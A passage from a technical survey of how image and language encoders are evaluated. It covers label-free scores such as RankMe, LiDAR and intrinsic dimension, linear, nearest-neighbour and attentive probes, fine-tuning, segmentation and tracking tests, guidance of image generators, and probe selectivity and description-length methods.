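For singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), each value's share of the sum is 0.25, the entropy is log 4, and RankMe is 4. For shares of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is 0.0295 + 3 × 0.0461 = 0.168, and RankMe is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, although the points in the second case lie nearly on a line.

A high effective rank can help because a linear probe can't add dimensions. If the vectors vary in only a few directions, so do the probe's outputs, which limits how many classes it can separate. This limit stops mattering once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Good accuracy on a task with many classes therefore requires a high rank, but a high rank doesn't guarantee it.

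Garrido and colleagues tested the score on 110 encoders from five training methods. Choosing a setting by RankMe instead of by labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average. They warned against using it to compare different training methods. A few encoders with the highest possible rank also performed badly. They computed the score on the output of the projector, a small network added on top of the encoder during training. Users normally discard the projector, and published models rarely include it.

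**α-ReQ.** This score describes how quickly the variance falls from one axis to the next. It assumes that the ith largest variance follows

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

and estimates α as the downward slope of a straight line through the variances on logarithmic axes. At α = 1, the second axis has half the variance of the first and the tenth has a tenth. The proponents of α-ReQ expect the best representations to have α near 1.

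The estimate of α depends on which part of the curve the evaluator fits. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, found that changing the fitting range changed the correlation between α and accuracy on a flower dataset from +0.32 to −0.29. With their own range, encoders with α closer to 1 were no more accurate, and on three of six datasets they were significantly less accurate. In one of Garrido's comparisons, choosing the learning rate by α-ReQ gave 36.2% accuracy, while choosing it by RankMe gave 59.7%.

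**LiDAR.** Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, modified effective rank so that it counts only directions that help with the pretext task. They treat each image as a class of its own, with its altered copies as the members. One covariance matrix, Σ_b, describes how the average vectors of different images vary. Another, Σ_w, describes how copies of the same image vary around their average. LiDAR takes the eigenvalues of

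Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

and applies the RankMe formula to them. Suppose two coordinates have a variance of 1 between images and 0.1 between copies, while two others are pure noise that changes from copy to copy. The eigenvalues are 10, 10, 0 and 0, so LiDAR is 2. RankMe, computed on the same copies, is almost 4.

The test most favourable to LiDAR used I-JEPA, which predicts the vectors of hidden image regions. During training, the rank rose sharply early and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. When Thilak and colleagues varied one setting at a time, Kendall's τ with probe accuracy was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR. Selecting an encoder by RankMe gave 56.8% accuracy and selecting by LiDAR gave 67.9%, while the best available encoder had 70.6%.

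But part of the gain came from the inputs. RankMe computed on altered inputs reached 0.75 and selected an encoder with the same 67.9%. When the researchers chose all the settings at random, plain RankMe reached 0.83, LiDAR 0.84 and RankMe on altered inputs 0.90.

**Intrinsic dimension.** The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates how many numbers it takes to describe a vector's position among its close neighbours. For each vector i, the evaluator finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes the ratio μᵢ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the dth power of its radius, so when d is large the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. The probability that the ratio exceeds m is m^(−d). Half of all ratios exceed 2 on a line, but in ten dimensions half exceed only 1.07. The best estimate from N vectors is

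d = N / Σᵢ log μᵢ

If the logarithms average 0.1, the intrinsic dimension is 10. The method underestimates somewhat above about 20.

A good representation is supposed to have a low intrinsic dimension but a high RankMe score. It can have both, just as a crumpled sheet of paper extends in three dimensions but is two-dimensional at close range.

### Noise, stretching and shuffling

Adding noise can raise RankMe. For example, a representation that separates its classes and has two equal singular values has a RankMe of 2. Appending two coordinates of random numbers, with singular values half as large, changes the singular values' shares of their total to 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and RankMe rises to 3.8. The new coordinates contain no information about the classes, and they make the probe slightly worse when it is trained on few labels.

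Stretching the weak directions of a representation can also raise its score. In the second RankMe example above, multiplying the three weak directions by 97 raises the score from 1.18 to 4, but a linear probe with no penalty on its weights can make exactly the same predictions by dividing the matching weights by 97.

| Change to the vectors | Class information | RankMe | LiDAR | Intrinsic dimension |
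|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise that differs between copies | Same | Rises | Nearly the same | Rises |
| Stretch weak directions | Same | Rises | Nearly the same | May change |
| Shuffle vectors among images | Destroyed | Same | Same | Same |

LiDAR handles noise and stretching correctly, and intrinsic dimension at least moves in the right direction when noise is added. But none of these scores detects shuffling, because none uses the content of the images. Selecting for the lowest intrinsic dimension is also risky, because an encoder that placed all images along one line in random order would score 1.

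### A test on 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues tested how well the scores work on 260 published vision models. Of these, 209 were trained with supervision, 32 with self-supervision, and 19 with a mixture of the two. The researchers computed seven label-free scores on each encoder's own output, because most published models come without a projector.

They compared the scores with accuracy on six datasets: everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), dishes (Food-101), flowers (Flowers-102), scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT). To save time, they fitted the linear classifier by least squares, which has an exact solution:

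W = (XᵀX + 0.001 I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the vectors and Y the labels. As a check, they also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image.

Many of the 260 models are closely related, such as one architecture in several sizes. Treating them as independent would make the correlations look more certain than they are, so the researchers used a cluster bootstrap. They grouped models with the same base architecture, vector length and training objective. Then, 1,000 times, they drew whole groups at random with replacement and recomputed the correlation. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty. They also corrected for the number of correlations they tested.

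The table gives rank correlations with accuracy under least squares (LS) and nearest neighbour (NN). Brackets mark values that did not differ significantly from zero.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, LS | NN | RankMe, LS | NN | Condition number, LS | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | (0.04) |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 | 0.22 | 0.37 | (0.16) | (−0.03) |
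| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.27 | (0.02) |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.69 | (0.09) | 0.31 | (0.15) | 0.19 |
| Places-365 | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.37 | (0.04) |
| EuroSAT | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Intrinsic dimension was the only score with a significant correlation in the same direction on all six datasets under least squares. The correlation was strongest for objects and flowers and weak for scenes and satellite images. If score and accuracy are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.60 means that the score ranks about 71% of model pairs correctly, and a correlation of 0.20 about 57%. The ImageNet figures deserve less weight because most of the models had trained on ImageNet.

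The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. With a least-squares classifier, it correlated significantly with accuracy on four datasets. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, three of those correlations disappeared and the fourth, for EuroSAT, fell from 0.55 to 0.33. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent success came from the least-squares solver, whose solution depends directly on this ratio. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a high condition number went with higher accuracy when it should make the solution worse. An evaluator who had used only one classifier would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the condition number.

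When the models were split by architecture, RankMe's correlation on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.24 across all models to between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four families. Across the six datasets and four families, its correlation was significant in 23 of 24 cases. The correlation for intrinsic dimension was significant in 16, and in ResNets it failed on four of the six datasets.

Model size probably explains much of RankMe's success within families, because larger models tend to be more accurate and to have longer vectors, which allow a higher rank. When the researchers divided RankMe by vector length, its correlation was significantly positive in only one of the 24 cases and significantly negative in eight. Intrinsic dimension did better in a similar check. After a correction for the number of parameters, it still predicted accuracy on every dataset except Places-365.

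The training objective mattered as well. Among the 32 self-supervised models, intrinsic dimension had correlations between −0.46 and −0.88 on every dataset except EuroSAT, while RankMe's correlation was significant only on Places-365 and EuroSAT. Another score, Self-Cluster, measures how far the vectors are from an even spread over a sphere, from 0 for an even spread to 1 when all vectors coincide. It did better than both on the first five datasets, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.91, but did not predict performance among supervised models. For choosing a self-supervised encoder, these results are therefore more relevant than the overall ranking, although 32 models, many of them related, are a small sample.

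### Uses

These scores are safest to use for detecting collapse. If RankMe is exactly 1, all the vectors lie along a single line, and no linear probe can recover the missing directions. A score slightly above 1 is only a warning, because a probe with no penalty on its weights can still use weak directions, as the stretching example shows. A high score is weak evidence of a good representation, since even a random mapping can have a high effective rank.

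Comparing settings or saved versions within one training recipe also works fairly often, as the results for RankMe and LeJEPA show, but we have to know whether a higher score goes with better or worse accuracy for that recipe. *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg, 2024) followed encoders through training on CIFAR-10 and measured how dispersed their vectors were by the entropy of a three-dimensional summary. Excluding the untrained network, the Pearson correlation between entropy and probe accuracy was 0.92 for SimSiam, a self-distilling method, and −0.83 for SimCLR, a contrastive one, so applying a rule learned from one method to the other would have meant picking the wrong versions.

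Label-free scores are a poor way to choose between published encoders with different architectures or training objectives, and they can't be used to tell which task an encoder suits. But for tasks other than classification, a labelled ImageNet probe may be no better. Garrido and colleagues compared RankMe with probe accuracy as ways to choose an encoder to fine-tune for object detection. In one comparison, the encoder with the highest RankMe scored 79.7 and the one with the best probe accuracy scored 78.2. In the other, both choices scored 81.0.

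## Linear probes, nearest neighbours and fine-tuning for image encoders

An evaluator with labelled images can test an encoder on an actual task, usually ImageNet classification, instead of measuring how its vectors spread through space. The standard ways to run this test differ mainly in how much new training they allow, and they can rank the same encoders in different orders.

### The protocols

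**Nearest neighbours.** This protocol, often written kNN, involves no training. The evaluator stores the vectors of the labelled training images, finds the k stored vectors most similar to each test image's vector, and lets them vote on the class. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, use the 15 nearest neighbours and give each a vote of

exp(s / 0.07)

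where s is the cosine similarity. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 counts about four times as much as one with 0.7.

**Linear probing.** A linear probe that sorts vectors of 768 numbers into ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 769,000 weights and about 1.3 million training images. Evaluators therefore usually fit it by gradient descent and stop after a fixed number of passes, so the result depends on the training recipe. *Stare at What You See* (2022) uses a typical recipe of 90 passes in batches of 16,384 images, with a learning rate that rises for ten passes and then falls to zero.

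**Fine-tuning.** The evaluator puts a new linear classifier on top of the encoder and trains the whole network with labels, so the score measures how good a starting point the encoder is for further training. Partial fine-tuning trains only the last few blocks, the repeated units that make up a transformer. Few-shot fine-tuning trains the whole network but uses only 10% or 1% of the labels. Full fine-tuning usually gives the highest accuracy but requires the most compute. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), this is why probing is becoming the preferred test for large encoders.

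### Settings that change the result

**Normalisation.** If one coordinate of an encoder's output vector ranges over hundreds while the others stay between 0 and 1, the distance between two vectors depends almost entirely on that coordinate, whatever it represents. Evaluators can prevent this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A linear classifier could in theory correct the scale through its weights, but gradient descent may not find those weights in the allotted number of passes over the data.

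Marks and colleagues found that normalisation greatly raised probe accuracy for some encoders, including SimSiam and the masked method MaskFeat, but made no difference for others, such as DINO, the self-distillation predecessor of DINOv3. A comparison without normalisation therefore penalises some encoders merely for the scale of their outputs. Normalisation also helped in fine-tuning when the dataset was small or training was short.

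**Class token or patch tokens.** A vision transformer computes a vector for the whole image, called the class token, and a vector for each patch. An evaluator can use the class token, the average of the patch vectors, or both. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a very small encoder they had trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. It reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the class token and 76.8% with the average. The same network reached 75.8% when trained on labels from scratch, so this choice determined whether the unlabelled training seemed to help or hurt.

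Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer for a linear probe is often not the last, and some protocols now use several layers. Weng and colleagues, for example, concatenate the vectors from four evenly spaced layers in their segmentation test. An encoder that scores well on this test may do worse for a user who has only its final output.

**Regularisation and learning rate.** The best probe settings differ between encoders, so using one fixed setting can favour some of them. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tries 25 settings for each kind of probe. This adds little computation, because most of the work is running images through the frozen encoder, which all the probes can share. Marks and colleagues instead gave every encoder the same typical settings, because published accuracies come from different sweeps and are hard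 to compare. A sweep is fairer to unusual encoders, but the evaluator has to choose the setting on images separate from the test set, because the best of 25 test accuracies is partly luck.

**Number of labels.** Using 1% of ImageNet leaves about 13 images per class. That is too few for training to change an encoder much, so the result depends more on the vectors it already produces. With all 1.3 million labels, a network can relearn much of what its later layers do. This difference explains some of the largest disagreements between protocols.

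### Masked and contrastive encoders

These disagreements are especially large for masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* and reported that linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy were largely uncorrelated across the versions they tried. One encoder scored 73.5% under a linear probe, 79.1% when they also trained half of its last block, and 81.0% when they trained the whole block. MoCo v3 had higher linear-probe accuracy than MAE but did worse at every level of partial fine-tuning, by 2.6 points when they trained four blocks.

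He et al. took this to mean that MAE learns strong features that a linear classifier can't use. That is likely, but a block trained on 1.3 million labels can also learn new features, so some of the gain may come from the labels.

Masked training doesn't always lead to a low probe score. *Stare at What You See* collects probe accuracies for several methods. MAE has 68.0% and two other early masked methods have 56.7%, compared with 76.7% for MoCo v3 and 78.2% for DINO. But MILAN, which also uses masking, has 78.9%. It is based on CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. The low scores therefore seem to depend on what the network has to predict rather than on masking itself. Most of these figures come from the methods' original papers, which used different settings, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

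Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same 5.7-million-parameter transformer with MoCo v3 and with MAE, for 400 passes through ImageNet each. They also trained a distilled version of MAE to copy the attention patterns of a larger MAE encoder as well as reconstruct pixels. The table gives the accuracy of all three, in per cent.

| Dataset (training images) | Linear probe: MoCo v3 | MAE | Distilled MAE | Fine-tuned: MoCo v3 | MAE | Distilled MAE |
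|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (2,000) | 93.2 | 48.9 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Pets (4,000) | 83.5 | 25.0 | 55.5 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 89.1 |
| Aircraft (7,000) | 44.8 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 79.2 |
| Cars (8,000) | 44.5 | 8.8 | 16.4 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (50,000) | 73.4 | 31.0 | 58.4 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (438,000) | 36.2 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
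| ImageNet (1.3 million) | 62.1 | 23.3 | 42.0 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

Under the linear probe, MoCo v3 beats plain MAE by a wide margin on every dataset. After fine-tuning, MoCo v3 wins by much less on the five smaller datasets and loses to MAE on the two largest. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the fine-tuned MoCo v3 encoder did worse than the same network trained from random weights, which reached 58.7%.

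MoCo v3 beats the distilled encoder on all seven datasets under the linear probe but loses to it on all seven after fine-tuning. Choosing between them by linear probe would therefore select the worse of the two for fine-tuning on every dataset.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversals to differences in which layers each protocol tests. A linear probe uses only the final output, while fine-tuning can keep good early layers and retrain the later ones. To check this, they kept only the first few trained blocks, gave the rest random weights, and fine-tuned the result. The early blocks provided most of the benefit on ImageNet, but the later blocks also mattered on smaller datasets, and more so as the dataset shrank. This fits the results for plain MAE, whose later layers were less useful for recognition than those of MoCo v3.

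Marks and colleagues suggest another cause, the encoder's architecture. In their data, encoders trained by reconstruction also gained more from fine-tuning, but many of these were vision transformers, while many of the others were convolutional ResNets. Two methods, DINO and MoCo v3, came in both designs, and in each case the transformer's fine-tuned accuracy was higher relative to its probe accuracy than the ResNet's. They conclude that architecture explains most of the gap. It may well explain part of it, but it can't explain the results in the table, where all three encoders have the same architecture.

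### Predicting accuracy on other datasets

People rarely need an encoder for ImageNet itself, so its ImageNet score is useful mainly if it predicts accuracy on other datasets. The strongest evidence for probes comes from Marks and colleagues, who tested 26 encoders in 2024. They measured each encoder's ImageNet accuracy using nearest neighbours, linear probing, and fine-tuning with 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They then used nearest neighbours, linear probing and fine-tuning to measure accuracy on eleven other datasets, which included bird species and ImageNet categories in other visual styles.

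Averaged over all the datasets and all three kinds of accuracy, the ImageNet linear probe had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the results elsewhere, and nearest neighbours had 0.84. For 26 unrelated encoders, a single correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.93, so the difference between the two protocols is negligible. They also ranked the encoders almost identically on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99 when the vectors were normalised.

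This average somewhat favours probes, because two of the three results being predicted were probe accuracies. Among the ImageNet scores, accuracy after fine-tuning with 10% of the labels best predicted fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet did worse. Its correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.73 on datasets with new categories and 0.61 on those with new styles. One likely reason is that most of the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many training steps as few-shot fine-tuning on ImageNet.

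Under every protocol, performance was harder to predict across changes of style than across changes of category. The scores also predicted only how the encoders ranked. Several encoders had almost the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet but clearly different accuracy on some of the other datasets, including the bird dataset.

A correlation of 0.85 is also compatible with reversals like the ones Wang and colleagues found, since it corresponds to about one pair of encoders in six being ranked in the wrong order. These errors may be concentrated in comparisons between different training methods, which are often the comparisons an evaluator cares about.

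The study mainly provides evidence about an earlier generation of encoders. All 26 were ResNet-50s or base-size vision transformers trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3, which is about 80 times the size of a base transformer, mainly on about 1.7 billion images. The study's correlations may hold for newer encoders, but it covered only classification, so they are not evidence about segmentation or depth estimation.

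### Attentive probes

Many recent evaluations add an attentive probe, which learns which patches to look at before it classifies the image. It keeps the encoder frozen, like a linear probe, but can use information that is spread over the patch vectors. In a simple version, the probe learns a query vector q and a matrix V. From the patch vectors xᵢ it computes

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ·q) / Σₖ exp(xₖ·q)

y = Σᵢ aᵢ V xᵢ

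and passes y to a linear classifier. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so y is a weighted average of the transformed patches.

Suppose a bird covers 10 of an image's 196 patches. A plain average gives those patches 5% of the weight. If their dot products with q are 4 higher than those of the background patches, each bird patch gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a background patch, and the bird's share rises to 75%. This weighting should help masked encoders in particular, because their training doesn't reward collecting information about the whole image in one vector.

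*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* compares about a dozen attentive probes and proposes a smaller one whose several queries can each attend to a different part of an object. For vectors of 768 numbers, 32 queries need 24,576 weights, while the standard attention calculation with a learned query needs about 590,000. The smaller probe outperformed linear probing and earlier attentive probes across several benchmarks and training methods, so a probe doesn't have to be large to benefit from attention.

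Some probes are large. The attentive probe that *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses to test video encoders has four transformer blocks, and the one in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) has 15.9 million parameters. That is about 5% of the size of the encoders it tests, but nearly three times the size of the entire network in the MoCo v3 and MAE comparison above. A probe this large can do a lot of processing of its own, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about how the encoder has arranged the information.

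*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* uses the same probe for every encoder, so that none benefits from a larger one. But a fixed probe can still suit one encoder's output better than another's, just as a class-token probe suits DINO better than MAE. Reporting several probes side by side is more informative because it shows whether the ranking of encoders depends on the kind of readout. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* reports four, including a linear probe on the average patch vector and two attentive probes.

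### Segmentation and tracking

Classification needs one prediction per image, while segmentation needs one for every patch. To measure segmentation during DINOv3's training, Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear layer on the frozen patch vectors and scored it by mean intersection over union. This metric divides the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap by the area that either one covers, then averages the result over the classes. For ImageNet, they used a linear probe on the class token. As described earlier, the ImageNet score kept rising while the segmentation score fell after about 200,000 steps.

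They traced the fall to the similarities between patches. At 200,000 steps, a patch was similar mainly to its neighbours and other parts of the same object. By 600,000 steps, it was also very similar to many unrelated patches. Over the same period, the patch vectors became more like the class token. Information about the whole image was spreading into the patches, which makes them harder to tell apart but doesn't harm a classifier that reads the class token.

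Their repair, Gram anchoring, holds the similarities in place. The rows of X_S are the current network's patch vectors for an image, each scaled to length 1, and the rows of X_G are those of an earlier version of the network, the Gram teacher. The added loss is

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ is the cosine similarity of two patches, so the loss adds up the squared changes in similarity over all pairs. If the similarity between a window patch and a sky patch was 0.1 in the earlier version and is 0.6 now, each of the two entries for that pair adds 0.25. But if all the patch vectors rotate together, the loss stays at zero. The network can therefore keep changing its vectors as long as it preserves their pairwise similarities.

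Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on after a million steps, when the damage was already severe. Segmentation improved markedly within 10,000 steps, while most whole-image scores changed little. Teachers taken from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps, whose own similarities were already damaged, gave worse results.

Segmentation scores can in turn mislead about other uses of the patch vectors. Weng and colleagues trained DINO encoders of four sizes with and without masked patch prediction, a component of DINOv3, and ran several tests on the frozen encoders. The table gives the results for the base size. Higher is better in every row.

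| Test | Without patch prediction | With patch prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| Segmentation | 65.6 | 67.9 |
| Object detection | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Finding altered copies of an image | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| Tracking objects in video | 61.8 | 55.5 |

The tracking test starts from an object's outline in the first frame and carries it forward by matching patch vectors between frames. If two dogs cross, the tracker has to tell them apart, but in a segmentation test the correct label for both is "dog". Patch prediction made patches of the same kind of object more alike, which helped segmentation and hurt tracking. Each setting had only one training run, so the half-point difference in finding copies may be chance. The drop in tracking was much larger, and matching accuracy between an image and a crop of it fell by 17 points. In the two larger sizes, however,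 patch prediction slightly improved tracking.

Gram anchoring only partly repaired the base-size encoder, raising its tracking score from 55.5 to 57.6. The score reached 61.4 when Weng and colleagues took the initial Gram teacher from the encoder without patch prediction. In the next larger encoder, ordinary Gram anchoring improved segmentation and detection but made tracking worse. Anchoring preserves whatever similarities the teacher has, so an evaluator who measures only segmentation could miss a loss in tracking.

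### Guiding an image generator

Encoders now also help train image generators. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Representation alignment speeds up the model's training by adding a loss that pushes its internal patch vectors towards those that a frozen encoder computes for the same image. Developers had generally assumed that encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy would work better for this.

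Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, tested the assumption on 27 encoders. They measured the quality of the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, an evaluator runs real and generated images through Inception, a fixed image classifier, and finds the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its internal vectors for each set. The distance is

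FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single coordinate, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower is better, and 0 means that both statistics match. FID is itself a proxy, since it depends on what Inception's vectors happen to record.

The linear probe, which Singh and colleagues applied to the patch vectors, had a Pearson correlation with FID of only 0.26 in absolute value. Four scores of spatial structure had correlations between 0.85 and 0.89. The simplest of these is

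average similarity of nearby patches − average similarity of distant patches

where similarity is the cosine and "nearby" means closer than half the width of the patch grid. None of the spatial scores needs class labels. If the variables are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.26 ranks about 58% of encoder pairs correctly, while 0.85 ranks about 82%.

The two rankings can differ greatly. PE-Core-G, which has 1.9 billion parameters, has a probe accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 70.7% for DINOv2. But after 100,000 training steps, the generator guided by PE-Core-G had an FID of 32.3, while the one guided by DINOv2 had a better FID of 19.3. After 400,000 steps the FIDs were 10.4 and 7.8, so the choice of encoder mainly affects how quickly the generator learns.

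But low probe accuracy is not an advantage in itself. Singh and colleagues point out that PE-Spatial-B, with a probe accuracy of 53.1%, guided a large generator better than WebSSL-1B, with 76.0%. In their results for a smaller generator, WebSSL-1B did better, with an FID of 23.5 compared with 24.3 for PE-Spatial-B.

A correlation across 27 encoders, several of them from the same families, could also have some other cause. Singh and colleagues therefore changed the patch vectors directly. They added a multiple of DINOv2's class token c to every patch vector p:

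p_new = p + αc

As α rose from 0 to 0.5, probe accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector to every patch makes the patches more alike. For example, two unit vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. If c is a unit vector at right angles to both, adding 0.5c to each raises their similarity to 0.2. DINOv3's patches similarly drifted towards the class token during long training.

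Singh and colleagues made the opposite change by subtracting most of the average patch vector from every patch and rescaling the result. FID improved from 32.4 to 21.7 with PE-Core-G, from 26.1 to 18.4 with WebSSL-1B and from 19.1 to 17.7 with DINOv2. Together, the two experiments provide much stronger evidence than the correlations do that the contrast between patches affects how well an encoder can guide a generator.

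### Choosing a protocol

The safest rule is to test the encoder the way its user will use it, with the same vectors, about the same number of labels and the same amount of further training. The table applies this rule to common uses.

| Planned use | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Search or clustering with frozen vectors | Nearest neighbours, with the distance and normalisation that the search will use |
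| Classification with a frozen encoder | Linear and attentive probes on normalised vectors, with a separate sweep for each encoder |
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | Fine-tuning on that dataset or, if it isn't available yet, on 10% of ImageNet |
| Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labels | Full fine-tuning, since a linear probe can reverse the order |
| Segmentation or depth estimation | A linear layer on the patch vectors, scored on the same task |
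| Tracking or matching parts of images | Direct matching of patch vectors, without training |
| Guiding an image generator | A spatial-structure score for a shortlist, then short training runs |

Nearest neighbours and linear probes can share one pass of the images through the encoder, so running both takes little extra compute. Their rankings of encoders should be close when the vectors are normalised. If an encoder does well on one and badly on the other, the evaluator should first look for a mistake in the scaling or the probe's learning rate. If an attentive probe does much better than a linear probe on the class token, the useful information is probably spread over the patches. Which of these two scores to use then depends on whether the user's own system will use the patches.

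Fully fine-tuning every candidate often takes too much compute. In that case, few-shot fine-tuning can cut the list to two or three encoders, preferably including some trained with different methods, because proxy scores have been most clearly wrong when comparing encoders across methods.

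## What high probe accuracy shows about a representation

Researchers also use probes to find out what a representation contains, as distinct from how well it transfers to new tasks. If a linear probe can read a verb's tense or an object's position from a vector, they often conclude that the model "represents" that property. This can mean three things:

- **Decodable.** Someone with labelled examples can recover the property from the vector.
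- **A main axis.** The property accounts for much of the variation among the vectors.
- **Used.** The model's output depends on this information.

High probe accuracy directly supports only the claim that the property can be decoded from the representation, and even then the evaluator has to check how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe uses the vector for each word in a sentence to label the word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could score well by identifying the word from its vector and assigning that word's usual tag, even if the vector contained nothing about grammar.

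*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. The method assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and that tag is the correct answer wherever the word appears. If "run" gets tag 12, then 12 is correct in both "a run" and "they run". These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

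The table gives results for ELMo, a language model from 2018. The untrained network in the first row has random weights and takes ELMo's vectors for single words as input.

| Vectors | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
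| First layer | Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer | Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the first layer, the large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from memorising. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags and makes it much more selective.

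Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on the second layer are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network. But they have a harder time memorising random tags, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that they rely less on recognising the word and more on what the model has computed about grammar.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that the representation can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the vectors contain. The paper's own probe reached 74% on random labels, which would make it unselective, although its other tests suggested otherwise. Low selectivity therefore means that memorisation could explain a result, but it doesn't prove that it does.

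### Simple probes or accurate ones

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. If the aim is to estimate how much information a vector R contains about a tag T, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the vector, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits. With four equally likely tags, H(T) is 2 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.8 bits shows that the vector contains at least 1.2 bits about the tag. A better probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that it contains at least 1.7, which is closer to the truth.

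By the same theory, the vectors from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, as long as no two sentences get the same vectors. The total amount of information is therefore rather uninteresting, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more BERT's vector for a word reveals about grammar than the word alone. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages.

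The two camps are largely answering different questions, since Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information is there while Hewitt and Liang care about how easily a probe can get at it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction directly. Suppose that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs

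−log₂ p

bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. The total is small if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers had 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's input vectors, which don't take the rest of the sentence into account, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still needed fewer bits, 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov also found that description length was stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy was not. Description length is the better measure for judging whether a representation makes a property easy to extract.

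### Why random features are enough

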